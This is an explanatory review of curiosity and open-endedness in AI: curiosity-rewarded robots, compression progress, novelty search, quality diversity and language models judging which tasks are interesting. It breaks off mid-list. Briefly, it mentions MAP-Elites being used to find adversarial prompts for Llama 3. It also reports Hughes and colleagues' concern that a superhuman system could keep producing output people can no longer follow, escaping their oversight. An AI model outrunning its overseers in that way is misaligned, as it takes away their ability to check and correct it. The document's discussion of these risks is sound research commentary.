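A chart from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), shows robots learning tasks much faster when they are rewarded for curiosity. The chart is based on *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), which later appeared in *Science Advances*.

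The robot is a simulated vehicle with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. It hears commands such as "push red cube". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands, and Tinker and colleagues trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120. The robot receives reward for carrying out the command, for varied movements and for information gain.

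After 60,000 rounds of training, the ten robots given a curiosity reward carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41% for robots without the reward. The robots without it reached 80.8% when Tinker and colleagues trained them for twice as long. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training time in this experiment, but Tinker and colleagues conclude that it isn't strictly necessary for the skill to emerge.

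The variety of commands also mattered a great deal. When Tinker and colleagues cut the number of possible commands from 180 to 48, and again trained the robots on a third of them, the curious robots' success rate on commands they hadn't practised dropped to 29%.

The robots also played. Halfway through training, they kept knocking objects over, although no task required it, according to OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*.

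The result needs some care because the study measures something closely related to learning progress, not learning progress itself. The information gain here is about the robot's present situation, not the lasting rules of its world. A robot that opens a drawer whose contents somebody keeps rearranging would gain this kind of information every time, even after learning everything there is to know about drawers.

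The other reason is a second voice, which names what the robot has just done whenever that matches one of the possible commands. The 85.1% comes from robots that were curious about this voice as well as about sight, touch and the position of their arm, and robots without curiosity about the voice did worse. But the voice only names actions the designers had chosen as commands, so some of the gain comes from curiosity about the voice steering the robot towards those actions.

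### Predicting progress before paying for it

All these rewards arrive late, because the robot has to work on the puzzle before it can find out whether the work was worthwhile. In Schmidhuber's design, the compressor runs alongside the agent and may take many steps to test an improvement, so the reward can come long after the action that led to it. He says this may put a heavy burden on the learning algorithm, which has to determine which action led to the reward.

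This hardly matters with three rooms, because the robot can try them all. A system that invents its own problems, though, can't train on every one to find out which ones it learns from. It could learn to predict its own progress, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain why this is difficult. The correct prediction keeps changing as the system learns, each example may require a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which item in a large batch led to the improvement.

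One proposal is to treat interest as a forecast. In everyday speech, calling something interesting often means that there is more to find out about it. The question is whether a system can use its past compression progress to predict how much more it will make.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a curve called a complexity–runtime profile, which shows the length of the shortest program that can reproduce some data within a given number of steps. For example, the data might be a million binary digits of π. A program that must run very fast can do little except contain all the digits, so it is about a million bits long. With more time, a far shorter program can calculate π instead. The curve therefore stays flat and then drops as the time limit increases. Each drop is a breakthrough that extra computing made possible. To make interest depend on the observer, they draw the curve for a new object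 joined to the system's compressed past experience.

Now suppose a system has followed the curve up to some point and the last drop was a while ago. They prove that the probability of another drop is

P = 2^(−s + O(log n))

where s is how long the curve has been flat and n is the length of the data. Each further unit of stagnation halves the chance. The amount of progress to expect shrinks in the same way. The size and number of earlier drops make almost no difference, which is surprising, since practical systems often go by the size of the most recent progress.

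The formula is imprecise because the term O(log n) stands for a correction of unknown size that grows with the logarithm of n. For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so a stagnation of 10 or 20 units may be meaningless. The units are bits of program length, and each length stands for the longest time that any program of that length can run before it stops. This time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber admit that most of the running times in the theorem are physically impossible.

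A forecast also needs a *prior*, which is an assumption about what kinds of data the world tends to produce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three, each with its own version of a monkey at a keyboard:

- With the *length prior*, the monkey types the data directly.
- With the *algorithmic prior*, it types a program, and the data is whatever the program prints. Data with hidden structure is much more common in this world.
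- With the *speed prior*, it has to type a time limit before the program, which makes slow programs rare.

The choice of prior greatly changes how much progress to expect. Suppose the best description so far is 1,000 bits long and the search has reached programs of 200 bits. If the description gets shorter again, its predicted final length is about 998 bits under the length prior and about 600 under the algorithmic prior. The predicted drop is therefore about 200 times larger under the algorithmic prior. A drop is also about 800 times more likely, so expected progress is about 160,000 times larger, although it may be tiny under both priors. The speed prior predicts practically no further progress.

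The curve alone isn't enough to tell what is promising. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that knowledge of a subject works like a better prior, so a mature system would expect to learn more from a mathematical proof than from a noisy recording. A system new to its world has only the curve and a guess about what kind of world it is in.

To test whether the pattern holds at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. They tried about 120 million programs in a system that repeatedly rewrites a string of letters, about 34 million in Rule 110 (a row of cells that change according to their neighbours), and about 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. They stopped any program still running after 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement was left on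 average. The speed prior gave less pessimistic estimates than in the theory.

This checks the mathematics thoroughly but has little to do with robots yet. The Brainfuck programs were at most 11 instructions long, and the check didn't involve a learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a good learner would stay close to the ideal curve.

In a further experiment with the OIST robots, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine out of ten robots did fairly well on the swapped commands at first, then got worse as they picked up the general rule, and finally did better than before. This suggests caution, because a system that dropped tasks once its success rate stopped improving might have given up in the middle. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect that in subjects such as biology or the weather, where each discovery raises new puzzles, a long record of progress should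 count for more than their priors allow.

### Endless things to learn

Even a perfect forecast of learning progress would not solve the bigger problem that many learnable things are pointless. The kitchen robot might learn to lay out twelve different pieces of cutlery in a certain order, raising its success rate from zero to 100%, and then start on another order. If it keeps a separate score for each order, every new one offers fresh learning progress. There are 479,001,600 possible orders, which would last about 900 years at one a minute.

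A decent learner wouldn't keep doing this for long. After a few arrangements it would have the general skill of putting a given piece in a given place, and the remaining orders would teach it nothing. Compression progress accounts for this because it is measured on a single description of everything and doesn't reward memorising, which gives it an advantage over scoring each task separately.

But it doesn't get rid of trivia that have patterns of their own. Every tap in a city drips at its own rate, and every saucepan rings at its own pitch. Worse, a reward measured in bits favours whatever takes up the most room in the record. A repeating wallpaper pattern that fills the camera's view could save millions of bits, while a rule linking a faint hiss to a gas leak might save a few dozen.

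Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish objects that are compressible by themselves, as wallpaper is, from objects that shorten the description of what the system already knew, or whose own description becomes much shorter because of that knowledge. They consider the second kind interesting in context, which is close to what people mean by a deep idea. However, their measure adds all the bits together, so a thousand bits saved on wallpaper count the same as a thousand bits saved by connecting two areas of knowledge.

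People also enjoy learning useless things. Schmidhuber recalls learning to juggle three balls as an adult and noticing an "idiotic grin" on his face in the mirror whenever he improved. If juggling is worth learning for its own sake, it is not a flaw in a signal that it picks out juggling. This argument is less convincing as a defence of spending a nine-hundredth year on cutlery.

Learning progress therefore answers the selection question much better than prediction error does, but the answer is still incomplete. It depends on the learner, so the same book can be too easy for one system and too hard for another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber see this as a reason not to rely on language models' judgements, since what teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing. Learning progress also needs no human example and could work in a world with made-up physics. It is incomplete because it ranks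 things by how much can be learned from them, and some things, such as a gas leak, are important for other reasons.

Rewarding learning progress does little to give a robot something at stake. Oudeyer and colleagues call their signal a drive in the same sense as the drives to maintain food or heat levels, except that the robot must maintain learning progress. But a robot that stops making learning progress continues to exist, so enactivists would not count this as a stake.

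### Whether compression tracks usefulness

The best reply to the problem of trivia is that patterns are useful in general, even if nobody can say in advance what for. Schmidhuber argues that a short explanation of the past usually captures a regularity that also helps to predict the future. Any system with goals should therefore compress its experience so that it can plan better. He would build in a drive to compress from the start, because a system that rarely gets outside rewards would take too long to learn that compression is useful.

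*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a survey by Lopes and Montesano (2014), gives a similar justification for an early period of play. The learner isn't solving any task during that time, but it can adapt better to a wide range of problems later. On this view, being prepared requires some wasted effort on cutlery, much as children learn plenty of skills they never need.

The reply is plausible and fits the OIST study, in which robots with a reward for information gain learned their set tasks faster. But it assumes, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Csaky turns the same idea into a testable hypothesis that changes that increase learning progress will also tend to increase an agent's useful control over its surroundings, across many tasks. He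 hasn't tested it, and he accepts that there are exceptions, such as the motions of the planets, which are easy to predict but impossible to control.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it implies only that learnable things are useful on average. That doesn't help a robot with one afternoon choose which of a thousand learnable patterns to start with. The best choice depends on what problems the robot will face later. Many of an animal's problems come from its body, since it will get hungry and cold whatever it finds interesting. The kitchen robot's problems come from the people who want it to make tea.

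## Novelty search and open-ended search

Novelty search doesn't need a model that makes predictions, unlike rewards for prediction error and learning progress. As in any evolutionary search, a program keeps a population of candidates, copies some with small random changes and discards others to make room. Normally the program copies the candidates with the highest *fitness*, a score for how close each comes to a goal. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) proposed ignoring the goal and copying the candidates whose behavior differs most from what the search has produced so far.

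Novelty search is meant to avoid *deception*. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) explains this problem with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To get free, you have to push your fingers together first, which looks like a step backwards, because pulling them apart doesn't work. A program that scored every attempt by how far apart the fingers were would discard that necessary first move.

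The same thing happens when a program evolves a walking robot and scores it by how far it travels. The first candidates all fall over, and the best score goes to whichever lands furthest from the start. A candidate that swings its legs rhythmically and then falls on the spot scores badly, although it is closer to walking. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate steps "stepping stones", and argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write a score that rewards them.

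### How the algorithm works

Novelty search repeats four steps:

1. The program runs each new candidate and records its *behaviour descriptor*, a list of measured features. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it ended up.
2. The program finds the k candidates with the most similar descriptors, looking through both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. The average distance to these neighbours is the new candidate's novelty.
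3. The program copies the candidates with the highest novelty, with random changes.
4. If a candidate's novelty is above a threshold, the program adds it to the archive, so that the search doesn't drift back to places it has already been.

As a formula, the novelty of candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i from 1 to k

where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the distance between two descriptors. In 2008 Lehman and Stanley used k = 15 and a population of 250. The archive threshold fell by 5% if 2,500 candidates went by without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four got in during that time.

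Here is a small example with k = 3. Suppose the goal is at (2, 12), behind a wall. Three earlier robots stopped in a dead end just below it, at (2, 8), (2, 9) and (3, 9), and a fourth stopped far away at (9, 0). Two new robots finish their runs:

| | Stops at | Distance from goal | Distances to three nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | (2, 10) | 2.0 | 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 | 1.5 |
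| Robot B | (5, 5) | 7.6 | 4.2, 4.5, 5.0 | 4.6 |

A search for the goal would copy robot A, which is stuck in the dead end, while novelty search would copy robot B. Once three robots have stopped within one unit of (5, 5), another that stops there scores at most 1, so novelty search starts to favor robots that stop elsewhere.

### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested this in mazes with a simulated robot controlled by a small neural network. The network received the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. The robot had 400 time steps to get within five units of the goal. They compared novelty search with two variants of the same program, one that scored robots by their distance from the goal and one that scored them at random. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robots in a run.

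Novelty search and goal-driven search both solved the medium maze in every run, but novelty search needed about a third as many robots (18,274 on average, against 56,334). Random scoring succeeded in 21 runs. In the hard maze, where a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, random scoring in four, and goal-driven search in three (a later passage in the 2011 paper gives four).

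The 2011 paper added a two-legged robot in a physics simulation, which could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. The descriptor was the position of its centre of mass at every second of a 15-second trial. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, while robots bred for distance walked 2.88 metres. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one bred for distance walked 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the runs that bred robots for distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

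These are strong results, and others have replicated the maze result. In *Surprise Search*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis ran novelty search 50 times in the same hard maze, and it succeeded 48 times. But Lehman and Stanley had picked the maze because it was deceptive. Every robot also had a compass pointing to the goal, so the goal was absent only from the scoring.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search works because the environment limits how many ways a robot can behave differently. A walled maze has only so many places to stop, and countless different networks that get stuck in the same corner all count as one behaviour. Once the easy places are no longer novel, a robot can score well only by steering around walls. Similarly, a walking robot runs out of new ways to fall over. The program they used also starts with tiny networks and adds to them gradually, so it tends to try simple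 behaviours before complicated ones.

They suggest that a checkers program could even learn to win by losing in a different way each time, until it ran out of ways to lose. This seems optimistic, because the number of ways to lose at checkers is enormous, and the idea would only work with a descriptor that grouped them into a manageable number of kinds.

### Too much room

Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search where the world doesn't limit behaviour. They removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs. A robot can easily do something new by stopping at a different spot in the empty space, but it learns nothing about navigating corridors that way. Goal-driven search did no better, solving the maze in two of 100 runs.

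One remedy is to require minimal competence. Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, start from the idea that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, and that evolution keeps finding new ways to meet them. Their algorithm gives a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fails a minimal test, however unusual it is. It solved two mazes more consistently than plain novelty search or a search for the goal.

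A maze robot only has to pass a test that somebody wrote, so the comparison with survival overstates what it has at stake. If it fails, the program deletes it, and the robot has done nothing to keep itself in existence.

Gravina and colleagues' *surprise search* instead rewards behaviour that departs from where the population seems to be heading. The program groups the robots' stopping places into clusters, then extends a straight line from each cluster's centre two generations ago through its centre in the last generation. If a centre moved from (2, 2) to (3, 3), the program predicts (4, 4) next. A robot that stops at (4, 4) then gets no reward, even if no robot has ever been there.

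Surprise search solved the hard maze in 49 of 50 runs and took 21,390 robots on average, compared with 27,167 for novelty search. The comparison slightly favors surprise search, because Gravina and colleagues tried many values for its number of clusters and kept the one that solved the most mazes, but left novelty search at its old settings. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) finds that, across 60 highly deceptive mazes, using surprise and novelty together, with competition between similar candidates, made the search faster and more reliable.

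### Splitting the goal instead of dropping it

Lehman and Stanley conclude that to achieve your highest goals, "you must be willing to abandon them". Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, reply that it can be enough to break the goal into pieces. They divided a deceptive maze into regions and scored each robot's progress towards the goal separately in each region. To choose a parent, the program puts the regions in a random order, keeps the robots that did best in the first, then the best of those in the second, and so on until one is left. It reshuffles the order for every parent, so a robot that is excellent in one unpromising region can still be chosen.

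This method failed to solve the maze with a single overall score, but with 4, 16 or 64 scores it succeeded and found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, a descendant of novelty search described below. Splitting each run into stretches of time worked about as well as splitting the maze into regions, so the division doesn't seem to need careful design.

Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times and didn't compare theirs with novelty search itself. They also relied partly on a standard score for the quality and variety of a collection, which Feiden and Garcke (2023) found to be a poor predictor of whether a method will solve a maze. Still, the result suggests that a search can escape deception while pursuing only the goal. If so, novelty may have helped in the earlier experiments mainly by preserving many kinds of candidates, which other methods can do too.

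### Quality diversity

Plain novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour it has already found. A robot that staggers to the goal scores as high for novelty as one that drives there smoothly. *Quality-diversity* methods therefore search for many different behaviours and for the best version of each.

MAP-Elites, the simplest of these algorithms, divides the possible descriptors into a grid of cells, each holding at most one candidate. The program picks a filled cell at random, copies its candidate with a random change, and works out which cell the copy belongs in. It puts the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the candidate already in it. A slow walker that hops on one leg competes only with other hoppers, so it can survive long enough to become a stepping stone.

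The method is now well known outside robotics. Google used it in AlphaEvolve to discover new mathematical facts, and Meta used it to find adversarial prompts for its language model Llama 3, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the group behind MAP-Elites.

### Who decides what counts as different

Everything so far depends on the behaviour descriptor, which a person chose. Any two candidates differ in countless ways, such as where they stopped, their top speed and how many left turns they made, so somebody has to pick the few differences that matter before the search begins.

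If the descriptor in the hard maze were instead the number of times each of the robot's two wheels had turned, the search would have no particular tendency to reach the goal, even with the same maze, robot and algorithm. A robot that drives in small circles near the start can produce almost any pair of numbers. The search would reward 40 turns on the left and 50 on the right, then 41 and 50, and could work through most of the possible pairs without a robot ever leaving the first dead end. Two robots that stopped at opposite ends of the maze would count as identical if their wheel counts matched.

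Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, compared two behaviour descriptors in three mazes, with 20 runs for each method. One descriptor was the robot's final position. The other recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours. A search that keeps finding new final positions must eventually find the goal, whereas a search could produce all 1,024 direction patterns without reaching it. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, from the same line of research, reports that searches driven by a descriptor unrelated to success could not find the best solutions when the maze was deceptive enough. It recommends using several descriptors at once.

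Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, isolated the effect of irrelevant information in the descriptor using a toy problem. A candidate had to move a point from one corner of a 100 by 100 grid to the opposite corner. When the descriptor was that point's position, the search took about 63,000 tries on average. When they added two points unrelated to the task to the descriptor, 21 of 70 runs failed even after two million tries. With three, 29 failed.

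They also tried treating pairs of positions as the same, as if folding the grid in half. Folding along the diagonal from start to goal merges positions with equal prospects, such as (3, 7) and (7, 3), and cut the average to about 27,000 tries. Folding along the other diagonal leaves just as many distinct behaviours but merges the goal with the start, so arriving at the goal earns no novelty, and only six of 70 runs succeeded.

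Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", and say they chose final position because reaching a location was what mattered in the maze. They also advise ignoring any differences that are "completely orthogonal to the objective". This advice is hard to follow without an objective in mind. Kistemaker and Whiteson call it ironic that a method meant to work independently of fitness relies on knowledge so closely tied to fitness.

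The best defence is that the method needs much less knowledge than a normal goal does. As Kistemaker and Whiteson say, the designer has to know which features affect success but not how they affect it. Two coordinates give the search much less information than a map of the route would. The descriptor can also be coarse. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into a grid of 16 squares and ignored differences within a square, the search still solved it, although it took about three times as long. They also lengthened the descriptor to 400 numbers by recording 200 positions along the robot's path, which did no significant harm.

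But it isn't easy to tell in advance which hints will work. When Lehman and Stanley used distance from the goal as the descriptor, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, because it treated places on opposite sides of the goal as the same. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared recording eight positions along the path with recording only the last. Recording only the last was better in the medium maze and made no significant difference in the hard one. In a star-shaped maze it was much worse, contrary to their prediction.

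Novelty search is good at finding what is worth pursuing once somebody has specified which differences matter. Leaving wheel turns off the list of differences that matter is the same sort of judgement as leaving fridgeons off it. In a maze the right choice is obvious, because people have long experience of finding their way to places. In a simulated world with made-up physics, the designer might be no better than the program at picking out the differences that matter.

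### Letting the program choose the descriptor

The program can instead learn its own descriptor. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, compressed a robot's raw sensor data into a few numbers and used those as the descriptor. These learned descriptors worked about as well as hand-designed ones and led to behaviours that were new in more respects. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, built descriptors from how often a robot gets into each situation and what it does there, and found varied behaviours in several simulated control tasks.

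These results show that a person doesn't have to name the features, though somebody still has to pick the sensors and the tasks. A deeper problem is that summarising how behaviours differ doesn't show which differences matter. If a robot with a camera spent its time in front of a TV with many channels, much of the descriptor would probably encode the channel, and each new channel would count as new behaviour. Learning progress has a similar problem with learnable trivia.

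*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) makes a similar point about earlier methods with learned descriptors, which maximise variety regardless of what anyone will later use it for. It also describes an alternative, which is to search for the mixture of ready-made descriptors that best helps a robot recover from damage. That is a sensible standard of relevance, but it reflects the engineers' interest in having a working robot, whereas an injured animal has its own reasons to recover.

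Another possibility is to do without descriptors. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) presents a system that evolves mazes and maze-solving robots together and lets any that meet a minimal criterion reproduce. Without an archive, a single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and robots that could solve them. This is probably the best answer to the objection so far, because nobody had to define what counts as a difference. However, people still chose the criterion and the maze environment.

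### Novel and learnable, for an observer

Lehman and Stanley proposed defining open-endedness as simply the continual production of novelty. But they recognized that a search in a maze can go on forever after it reaches the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different spots, and that a person watching would find this underwhelming.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore add a second condition. In their definition, a system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces, which they call artifacts, are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after studying the first t, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. Then:

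- The system is *novel* if for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has studied, something harder to predict is always still to come.
- The system is *learnable* if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Studying more of the earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict.

Their informal example is a research student who follows the papers of another lab. With some invented numbers for the student's errors, it might look like this:

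| Papers read so far | Error on paper 10 | Error on paper 20 | Error on paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

The lab's work is novel because the errors grow along each row, and learnable because they shrink down each column. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a student who knows Newtonian mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics more surprising, and modern particle physics far beyond what they could predict, but reading the earlier work helps them predict the later work.

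The definition excludes the noisy TV. Once the observer has learned that the static is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static stops being novel. If somebody keeps switching the TV to arbitrary new channels, it may stay novel, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it isn't learnable.

The definition has no separate term for interest. Hughes and colleagues put it into the observer's choice of ℓ, which determines the kinds of error that count. Their student ignores a paper's font and studies its method closely. A student of typography might do the opposite, and the definition would work equally well for both. The choice of ℓ thus plays much the same role as the behaviour descriptor, and the definition takes it as given, requiring only that the observer fix ℓ in advance, without knowledge of the system. An enactivist would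 ask why the student cares about methods, and the answer probably involves something the student has at stake, such as a thesis to finish.

### Why the observer is usually human

Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the observer. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, was open-ended for human experts because its moves surprised them and they could improve by studying them. For an imaginary oracle that already knew perfect play, nothing in AlphaGo's games would be new. Another example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs and a superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering finds them new and can learn from them.

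Hughes and colleagues allow any observer, including an AI system, and a system can even observe itself. But they call humans the "pre-eminent" class of observers for AI research, mostly for practical reasons. People want artifacts that are valuable to people. Having a human observer in mind also greatly narrows the search. They warn that in a domain as large as all of mathematics or all proteins, a system may otherwise end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

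Safety is the other reason Hughes and colleagues want human observers to come first. A superhuman system with a better memory than ours might keep finding its own output novel and learnable long after people could no longer follow it, which would prevent them from overseeing it properly.

These are reasons for people to build systems that interest people, and they don't imply that only a human, or only a living thing, can find something interesting. That aim is reasonable, but it means the system's standard comes from people, and it gives little guidance on what the system should pursue where no human knows what is valuable. The warning about useless proteins also suggests that being novel and learnable isn't enough, since a long series of useless proteins could be both.

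A person can't watch every step of a search that produces millions of candidates, so Hughes and colleagues suggest building a "proxy observer" into the system to steer the search towards what its human observers would find novel and learnable. Earlier systems used simple measures such as prediction error to do this. Hughes and colleagues propose replacing these with language models, which have learned from large amounts of human writing what people tend to find interesting.

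## Language models as judges of what is interesting

Hughes and colleagues want a language model to stand in for the human observer, and they build on an earlier method, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). *OMNI* asks a language model which tasks people would find worth learning next, and uses the answers to decide what a learning agent should practise. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who wrote the paper with two colleagues, had proposed novelty search fifteen years earlier.

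### Giving up on formulas

Zhang and colleagues came to doubt that anyone could write a formula for what is interesting. They cite Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a search that rewards novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface, and an agent that pursues learning progress can get stuck on trivial tasks such as rearranging cutlery.

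People can usually tell that such things are pointless, even if they can't explain why. Zhang and colleagues compare this to US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's remark "I know it when I see it". People write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, so a language model trained on their writing should have learned much of how they judge this, even though nobody spelled it out.

Zhang and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law applies to the language model too. They expect that if somebody trained a program to produce tasks that the model labels interesting, the labels would eventually become a poor guide to what is interesting. As a remedy, they suggest continuing to correct the model with fresh human ratings.

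### How OMNI picks a task

OMNI keeps learning progress as a way to find tasks that the agent is ready for, and adds a language model to remove the dull ones:

1. For each task, the program estimates the agent's learning progress from its success rates.
2. A language model labels tasks as interesting or boring, given what the agent can already do.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
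4. It scales the weights so that they add up to 1, and picks tasks at random with those probabilities.

For the first step, the program corrects for luck. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability s and random play succeeds with probability r, the corrected score is (s − r)/(1 − r), which is zero for an agent that does no better than random play. The program keeps a running average of these scores, p, and a slower average, q, which smooths p again. The learning progress is

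LP = |f(p) − f(q)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f magnifies differences between low success rates. If q is 5% and p is 10%, the learning progress is 0.18, but if q is 80% and p is 90%, it is only 0.015. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a task also gets a high score when the agent is forgetting it.

In the second step, the language model is given only the names of the tasks, not the game itself. The program puts the task with the highest success rate on the interesting list, prompts the model to identify which of the other tasks are boring compared with it, sets those aside, and repeats this until it has sorted every task. For example, if the agent is best at "collect wood", the model should label "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring. The next task to join the interesting list might be "place table".

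The factor of 0.001 almost excludes tasks labelled boring. Suppose an agent has 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with the same learning progress. The labels would cut the share of practice it spends on boring tasks from 86% to 0.6%.

### The Crafter experiment

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools from them. The agent sees the part of the map around it and a code for its current task, and gets one point for completing the task. Zhang and colleagues gave it three groups of tasks:

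- 15 *interesting* tasks, such as collecting wood, placing a table and making an iron pickaxe.
- 90 *boring* tasks, which repeat one of the interesting tasks several times, such as "collect 7 wood".
- 1,023 *extremely challenging* tasks, which stand for everything far beyond the agent's abilities. The program simply counts every attempt at them as a failure.

GPT-3 did the labelling. Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with an agent that practised all tasks equally often and with one that used learning progress alone. They ran each method ten times for 100 million steps, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time. These are the median results:

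| Method | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on the 105 | Average success on the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 3% | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 42% | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 56% | 78% |

Learning progress accounts for most of the improvement over uniform sampling, because it keeps the agent away from the impossible tasks. The language model adds a good deal more. OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks (about 68) than the agent that used learning progress alone (about 46), although it hardly practised them. This is probably because an agent has to gather the same materials several times to make an iron pickaxe, so it learns to collect 7 wood without ever being set that task.

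Zhang and colleagues also built an *oracle*, a hand-written rule that gives full weight to their 15 interesting tasks and 0.001 to everything else. OMNI performed about as well as the oracle. They compared the two at four points in training, in Crafter and a second game, and found only one statistically significant difference.

### What the Crafter test can show

The near-tie with the oracle does not prove that GPT-3 can judge what is interesting, because Zhang and colleagues themselves decided which tasks were interesting and wrote three worked examples into the prompt. In the first, the player can already collect wood, and the sample answer marks collecting 2 or 3 wood as uninteresting. GPT-3 therefore had to continue a pattern that the researchers had shown it, and the oracle follows the same pattern.

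A much simpler method can do this too. Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that turns each task's description into a list of numbers and treats tasks with similar numbers as the same. This is close to novelty search, with the wording of the task as the behaviour descriptor. When the boring tasks were repeats, the simpler method did as well as OMNI.

Sentence comparison did significantly worse when Zhang and colleagues added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". A compound task looks new by its wording, but an agent that can do both halves has little to learn from doing them in a row. OMNI learned 96 tasks in this version, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. This is the better evidence that the language model does more than spot similar wording.

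Zhang and colleagues also removed enemies and hunger from the game, and with them seven of its 22 tasks, because an agent might otherwise fail to make a pickaxe through bad luck in a fight. This was a sensible way to reduce noise. But on the enactive view, needing food is what makes some things matter more than others, so the main experiment left out what a language model is supposed to replace.

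They later ran a smaller version in the unmodified game, with three runs of 30 million steps per method, and OMNI still performed best. But the language model still made the choices, so these runs don't show whether hunger could have guided them instead.

The experiment can therefore show that repetitive tasks waste an agent's time, that a language model can filter them out about as well as the researchers who added them, and that the agent learns more as a result. It can't show that the 15 tasks are the ones worth learning. The researchers had made every other task either a repeat or impossible, so the experiment couldn't have detected a language model that judged tasks better than they did.

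### Coloured blocks and kitchens

The second game, BabyAI, is a small grid of rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Zhang and colleagues made 1,364 tasks by stringing together up to five instructions, and used GPT-4 as the judge. OMNI's agent learned eight tasks, compared with four for learning progress and one for uniform sampling. The methods ranked in the same order as in Crafter, but all three agents did badly. OMNI's average success rate over all tasks was 0.75%.

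In AI2-THOR, a realistic three-dimensional kitchen, OMNI uses GPT-4 to propose tasks, such as slicing the potato, rather than drawing them from a fixed list. GPT-4 also writes the code that checks whether the agent has done each task. OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate of 60%, while the learning-progress agent learned two and the uniform agent learned none.

This comparison favours OMNI, because the other two agents had to practise randomly generated tasks. One such task combined breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up some bread. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so the result may mainly reflect GPT-4's ability to suggest tasks an agent can manage, which is useful but different from recognising what is interesting. On the other hand, the prompt for this test contained no worked examples, so GPT-4 relied on general instructions and what it already knew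 about kitchens.

### Having the model write the world

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, went further and had a language model write the environments as well. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed at. In each round, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a task from the archive at random, gathers the tasks most similar to it, and asks a language model for a new task that is interesting and learnable.
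2. A language model writes the task as Python code for a physics simulator, including the objects, the reward and a test for success. If the code fails to run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A separate request asks whether the finished task is interesting compared with the most similar ones in the archive. If the answer is no, the system throws the task away.
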